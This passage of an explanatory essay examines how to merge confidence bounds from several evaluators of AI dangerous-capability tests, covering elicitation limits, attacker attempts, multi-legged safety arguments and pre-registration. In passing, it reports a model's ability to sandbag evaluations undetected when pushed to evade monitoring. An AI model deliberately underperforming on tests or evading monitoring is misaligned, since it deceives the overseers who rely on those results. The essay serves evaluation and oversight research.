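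A merged bound could replace the bare score there, but the pass mark is also an estimate. Suppose apprentices solved 12 of 40 independent tasks, or 30%. The exact 97.5% lower bound on their success rate is 16.6%. A developer who wants to claim with 95% confidence that the model is worse than an apprentice can allow a 2.5% chance of error for each bound. The model's 97.5% upper bound then has to be below 16.6%, which is a much stricter requirement than being below 30%.

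The relevance of the measured rate is usually the weakest point. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability because nobody can tell whether the elicitation was good enough. In their main example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow vulnerabilities in a benchmark, and then 71% when another team gave it better tools. Merging results from more evaluators would not have corrected the 5% figure if they had all used the original tools.

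Their conclusion is too strong for a claim about a specific kind of attacker. They accept that a misuse evaluation only has to elicit more from the model than the attacker can, and that evaluators may have advantages such as fine-tuning or a version of the model without safety training. Those advantages could plausibly let evaluators outdo an amateur, but much less plausibly a state, which could have better data or steal the model. Goemans and colleagues also list attackers' private datasets as a possible flaw in their argument, and suggest a more cautious pass mark to address it.

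They also thought in 2024 that models were very unlikely to be capable of deliberately underperforming, but that judgement is out of date. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model can underperform on purpose without being detected when testers push it to evade monitoring. OpenAI has not found that Astra does this unprompted, but an evaluator can no longer assume that the model is incapable of sandbagging.

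An evaluator can catch some of these failures with a positive control, which runs the same test on a reference model known to have the capability. If the setup brings out the capability in only half of the cases where it should, the true rate could be twice the measured one, and an upper bound of 0.99% becomes 1.98%. This correction assumes the setup works equally well on both models, which would be false if only the new model sandbags.

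### From test tasks to acceptable risk

A valid bound on test tasks implies nothing about real targets unless the targets resemble the tasks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, by Kaur, makes this point in general form. Suppose a model always succeeds against one kind of software and never against any other. If that software makes up 0.5% of the test tasks, the success rate on the test is 0.5%, and an upper bound of 0.99% is correct. But if it makes up half of an attacker's targets, an attacker using the model succeeds half of the time.

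Goemans and colleagues suggest supporting this step with expert judgement and experiments on how people of different skill levels perform. They warn that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on. Having several evaluators choose tasks separately gives some protection, but only if the aggregator bounds the largest rate instead of assuming a common one.

The last step requires a threshold. Goemans and colleagues keep theirs qualitative because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical risk threshold reliably. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) object that no major regulatory framework defines acceptable risk in numbers, so nobody can check whether a system meets it. They want a public authority to set the acceptable failure probability before anyone uses a statistical method to test the system against it.

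Both positions are compatible with a merged bound, because a developer can commit to a numerical pass mark on a test while leaving the overall judgement of risk qualitative. Setting the threshold before seeing the bound, as Levy and Perl propose, matters more than the number chosen, because a developer who sets the threshold after seeing a bound of 0.99% will probably set it at 1%.

In aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per hour. Showing that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, so aviation relies heavily on how engineers design and build the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises most AI safety cases for arguing that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong, whereas a traditional safety case follows decisions from development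 to decommissioning. On that view, even a perfect merged bound would be only one part of a sound safety case.

### What the width means for an attacker

A success rate per attempt can look reassuringly small, but attackers can try more than once. If the rate is at most r and the attacker makes m independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is at most 1 − (1 − r)^m. The table applies this to three evaluators who each saw no successes in 300 attempts:

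| Attacker's attempts | Known independence (bound 0.33%) | Averaged e-values (0.99%) | Union bound (1.36%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33% | 0.99% | 1.36% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 9.5% | 12.8% |
| 100 | 28% | 63% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These are upper limits at 95% confidence, and the true risk may be zero. But a developer who relies on the bound alone can't rule out a 63% chance that someone with 100 attempts succeeds.

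For a single evaluator with no successes in n attempts, the limit simplifies to 1 − 0.05^(m/n), which depends only on m/n, the ratio of the attacker's attempts to the evaluator's. An attacker who can make as many attempts as the evaluator did may have up to a 95% chance of success. To keep the limit at 5% for an attacker with 100 attempts, the evaluator needs 5,841 attempts without a success. Three evaluators could divide these between them if their attempts were independent, but under arbitrary dependence each would have to make all 5,841.

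The attacker's attempts may also be related. If the model either always or never succeeds against a given target, a hundred attempts at one randomly chosen target are no more likely to produce a success than one attempt, and the limit stays at 0.99%. If the attacker instead chooses a hundred targets independently at random, the limit is again 63%. With no assumption about how the attempts are related, the union bound gives a limit of 99%.

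A developer can reduce the number of attempts by blocking suspicious accounts, but this is a safeguard, so the argument no longer rests on inability alone.

### When a conservative bound does harm

Suppose a regulator tolerates a 10% chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in ten attempts. The bounds of 0.33% and 0.99% pass and the bound of 1.36% fails, so the merging rule decides the outcome. If the attacker had one attempt, all three bounds would pass, and with 100 attempts all three would fail. In those cases a more conservative rule does no harm because the decision is the same.

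In the ten-attempt case, it could block a sound safety case. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% gives an attacker about a 1% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, far below the limit. A larger test would fix this. With 389 attempts per evaluator instead of 300, the union bound would pass as long as at least one evaluator saw no successes.

A developer who discovers the problem after testing has easier options. It can drop the correction and publish the lowest of the ordinary 95% bounds, which brings the figure back to 0.99% but means the error level can reach 15%. It can also hire fewer evaluators next time, because the union bound adds a penalty for each extra check even when the evaluators agree. Averaged e-values don't have this penalty, which is a good reason to prefer them.

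The margin added by the wider bound is far too small to cover everything else that might be wrong. Moving from 0.99% to 1.36% raises the bound by about a third, while better tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score fourteenfold.

### Adding up the doubts

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in part of the cyber template. They chose a fragment about detecting a new kind of attack and taking the model offline within seven days. The fragment has seven components, which must all hold. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, which they think would be extremely difficult to achieve.

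Barrett and colleagues calculated this in two ways, by multiplying the confidences and by adding up the doubts, which is the union bound again. They list independence among its assumptions, but only the product needs it. The two methods nearly agree when confidence in every component is high, but with the lower figures in their worked example, the product gives 20% confidence and the sum of doubts gives zero confidence.

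The same sum shows how much a better merged bound would raise confidence in the conclusion. Suppose a reviewer assumes the intervals are valid, has a 5% doubt about elicitation, 10% about whether the tasks resemble real attacks and 5% about the threshold, and adds the bound's 5% error level. The total doubt is 25%, so confidence in the conclusion is at least 75%. Reducing the error level to 1% would raise this minimum to 79%, but would take 54% more attempts to get the same bound. Halving the doubt about the tasks instead would raise it to 80%.

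Treating the error level as a reviewer's doubt about one published bound is a simplification, because the reviewer's confidence in that bound may be higher or lower than the procedure's coverage.

Even a small doubt about a bound can add more to the estimated risk than the bound does. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure that a model's success rate is below 0.99%. In the worst case, the model always succeeds if the reviewer is wrong. The chance of success on the next attempt could then be as high as 5.9%, and 5 percentage points of that come from the doubt. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) study this kind of reasoning for an expert who is less than certain of a claim in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*.

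### Arguments with more than one strand

Safety engineers have long tried to reduce such doubts by supporting a claim with two different arguments, or "legs". The safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station used two legs for its protection software. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) examines how much confidence a second leg adds.

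They begin with one leg based on testing. Let α be the doubt that remains if the leg's assumptions are true, and p the chance that they are false. If one cautiously treats the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, the total doubt is at most

α(1 − p) + p.

More testing reduces α, but the doubt can't fall below p, the chance that elicitation was inadequate. For an evaluator with α = 5% and p = 10%, the doubt is 14.5%, and even millions of further attempts would only bring it down to 10%.

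With two testing legs that both support the claim, p gives way to r, the chance that both sets of assumptions are false. This assumes, cautiously, that two sound legs are no better than one. For α = 10% and p = 10%, Bloomfield and Littlewood get the following results:

| Chance that both legs' assumptions are false | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81%, the same as for one leg |
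| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 89.1% |

This is the best argument for hiring several evaluators even when dependence keeps the merged bound from improving. If they use different tools and tasks, a mistake by one is less likely to undermine the whole case. But if they all use the same software with the same token limit, r is close to p and the extra evaluators add little.

A leg of a different kind can add more. In another of their examples, testing alone gives 81% confidence and a mathematical proof of correctness gives 90%, allowing for a 10% doubt about the assumptions of each. Together they give 98.1% if the two sets of assumptions are independent. Nobody can yet prove that a large language model lacks a capability, so an AI developer would have to use a weaker second leg, such as a trial of whether the model helps novices.

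Bloomfield and Littlewood are wary of assuming independence, because finding one assumption false suggests that the people involved do not understand the system well. They also cite a study of measurements of physical constants, in which physicists remained overconfident despite more than a century of checking by separate groups. AI evaluators have much less experience with their instruments than those physicists had.

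### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian aggregator would start with a probability for each possible success rate and each way the evaluators might be related, then update those probabilities using the evaluators' reports. This gives the probability that the model is dangerous, which is what a decision-maker usually wants. It also uses partial knowledge about dependence, which a worst-case guarantee has to ignore.

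The difficulty is choosing the prior on dependence. Suppose a model's success rate is either 0.1% or 1%, with equal probability, and three evaluators each report no successes in 300 attempts. The reports are either fully independent or copies of the same runs:

| Prior chance that the reports are copies | Probability that the rate is 1% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 6.2% |

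Allowing a 10% chance of copying makes the dangerous rate almost 40 times as probable as under independence. The reports can't be used to tell which assumption is right, because three zeros are likely under either one if the model is safe.

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) found the same sensitivity in a more realistic model. They combined a testing leg, which relies on an "oracle" to judge whether each output is correct, with a verification leg, which relies on a written specification. The model has 12 parameters besides the claimed failure rate, including the joint probability that the oracle and the specification are correct. In one example, the specification had a 20% chance of being wrong. The final doubt was 0.02% if the oracle was always right when the specification was wrong, and 9.8% if the oracle was always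 wrong too.

With favourable parameters, the second leg cut the doubt from 12% to 4.5%, but with others a successful verification *lowered* confidence. This happens because the model cautiously assumes that a system always passes verification against a wrong specification. Passing is then some evidence that the specification is wrong, and if the oracle tends to be wrong at the same time, the test results lose value too. Similarly, if evaluators share a broken tool that always produces zero successes, a third report of zero might make a reviewer more suspicious.

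Newer methods require similar judgements in other forms. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) recommends cumulative fusion for independent evidence and averaging fusion for dependent evidence. This resembles the choice between multiplying and averaging e-values, and the user still has to know which case applies. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) describes a method based on Bayesian networks that requires a combining rule, a residual uncertainty and a weight for each supporting claim at every step of the argument.

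A Bayesian analysis is most useful as a supplement to the bound for arbitrary dependence. The developer can publish that bound and then show how the probability of danger changes over a range of priors, so that a regulator can see which assumption the conclusion depends on.

### How much a clean result can prove

Kaur analyzes the limits of testing with the likelihood ratio, which measures how far a result should change the odds between two hypotheses. A test's "evidential ceiling" is the largest change that one result could produce within a given budget. When a test produces no harmful result, Kaur compares a harm rate of p with an acceptable rate half as high. Each clean attempt multiplies the odds of the higher rate by (1 − p)/(1 − p/2).

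With p = 1%, 300 clean attempts reduce the odds by a factor of 4.5, and 900 independent clean attempts reduce them by a factor of 93. An aggregator who can't rule out duplicate runs may claim only the factor of 4.5.

Kaur also calculates how many prompts would keep the chance of a falsely clean result below 5%:

| True harm rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
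| 0.001% | 299,572 |

Kaur treats 100,000 independent trials as the most that is feasible, and the last row requires more. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should rely on other evidence rather than ask for larger benchmarks. The limit is generous for dangerous-capability tests. A prompt takes seconds, but AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at its simulated networks and has typically reported ten attempts per model. If all ten attempts fail, the upper bound on the success rate is still 26%.

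The severity of a mistake also matters. For a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, Kaur's rule requires 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

Kaur suggests that a safety case would be unsound if it claimed more confidence than the combined ceilings of its evidence allow. But Kaur has not formalised how to combine ceilings for different kinds of evidence, such as benchmarks, trials with human novices and expert opinion, and doubts that the idea would work in real safety cases. The merging rules for confidence bounds don't provide a way to combine these ceilings, because they apply only when every input concerns a rate that the aggregator can define.

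### Where upper bounds still matter

The inability argument has already failed for the most capable models in cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cyber capability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such models during development as well as at release. An upper bound on Astra's hacking success rate would add almost nothing to its safety case.

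Upper bounds remain useful for capabilities that developers judge to be below a threshold. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher biology threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance. Upper bounds are also useful for weaker models, especially those with downloadable weights, because their developers can't rely on safeguards that users can remove.

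The same mathematics applies to safeguards, where the rate is the chance that an attack succeeds. Trials are easy to miscount in this setting. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has carried out one trial. If three teams each run five such campaigns and none succeeds, the upper bound on a campaign's success rate is 18% if all 15 are independent, and 45% under arbitrary dependence.

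OpenAI's recent work on safety cases points towards this second kind of evidence. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and sets out early guidelines on technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes layers of protection such as sandboxing, alignment tests, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

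OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Because the pilot covers several subjects, it is unlikely to produce multiple bounds on the same dangerous-capability rate. Its findings would instead enter a safety case as separate pieces of evidence, and there is no agreed rule for merging them.

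The assessors' access may limit what they can find. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but a success rate published late may describe a version of the model that no longer exists.

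### What evaluators should agree before testing

Most of the information that an aggregator lacks would be cheap to provide if the evaluators planned for merging from the start. They and the developer should settle five things before the first attempt:

| Subject | What to agree |
|---|---|
| Target rate | The model checkpoint, the population of tasks, the tools, the token budget and the scoring rule, and whether the bound is for a common rate or the largest one |
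| Error levels | The threshold, the total error level, each evaluator's share and the merging rule, including any weights and the rate on which each e-value bets |
| Counts | Attempts and successes for every task, in an unlabelled list, with rules for refusals, cheating and technical failures |
| Task provenance | The author, source and template of each task, and a coded fingerprint for an independent body to check for overlap |
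| Fresh draws | A separate random draw of tasks for each evaluator from a private collection, and new runs for every attempt |

The threshold should come from a regulator or another body that doesn't gain from a pass. Each evaluator should also run a positive control and publish its result, since a clean result from a broken setup isn't evidence that the model lacks the capability.

The agreement must require publication whatever the outcome. Suppose a model's true success rate is 1% and three independent evaluators make 300 attempts each. Each evaluator has a 4.9% chance of seeing no successes, but the chance that at least one of them sees none is 14%. A developer who could withhold the other two reports could therefore present a report with no successes almost three times as often as the stated error level allows. Contracts that give the developer approval over publication should exempt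 the counts from that approval.

Finally, the evaluators should name a fallback in case the draws are not fresh. If the independent body finds no overlap in tasks or runs and no other link between the evaluators' errors, the aggregator multiplies the e-values. Otherwise the aggregator averages them. The body should decide which case applies from the task fingerprints, run logs and setup records before it sees any scores.
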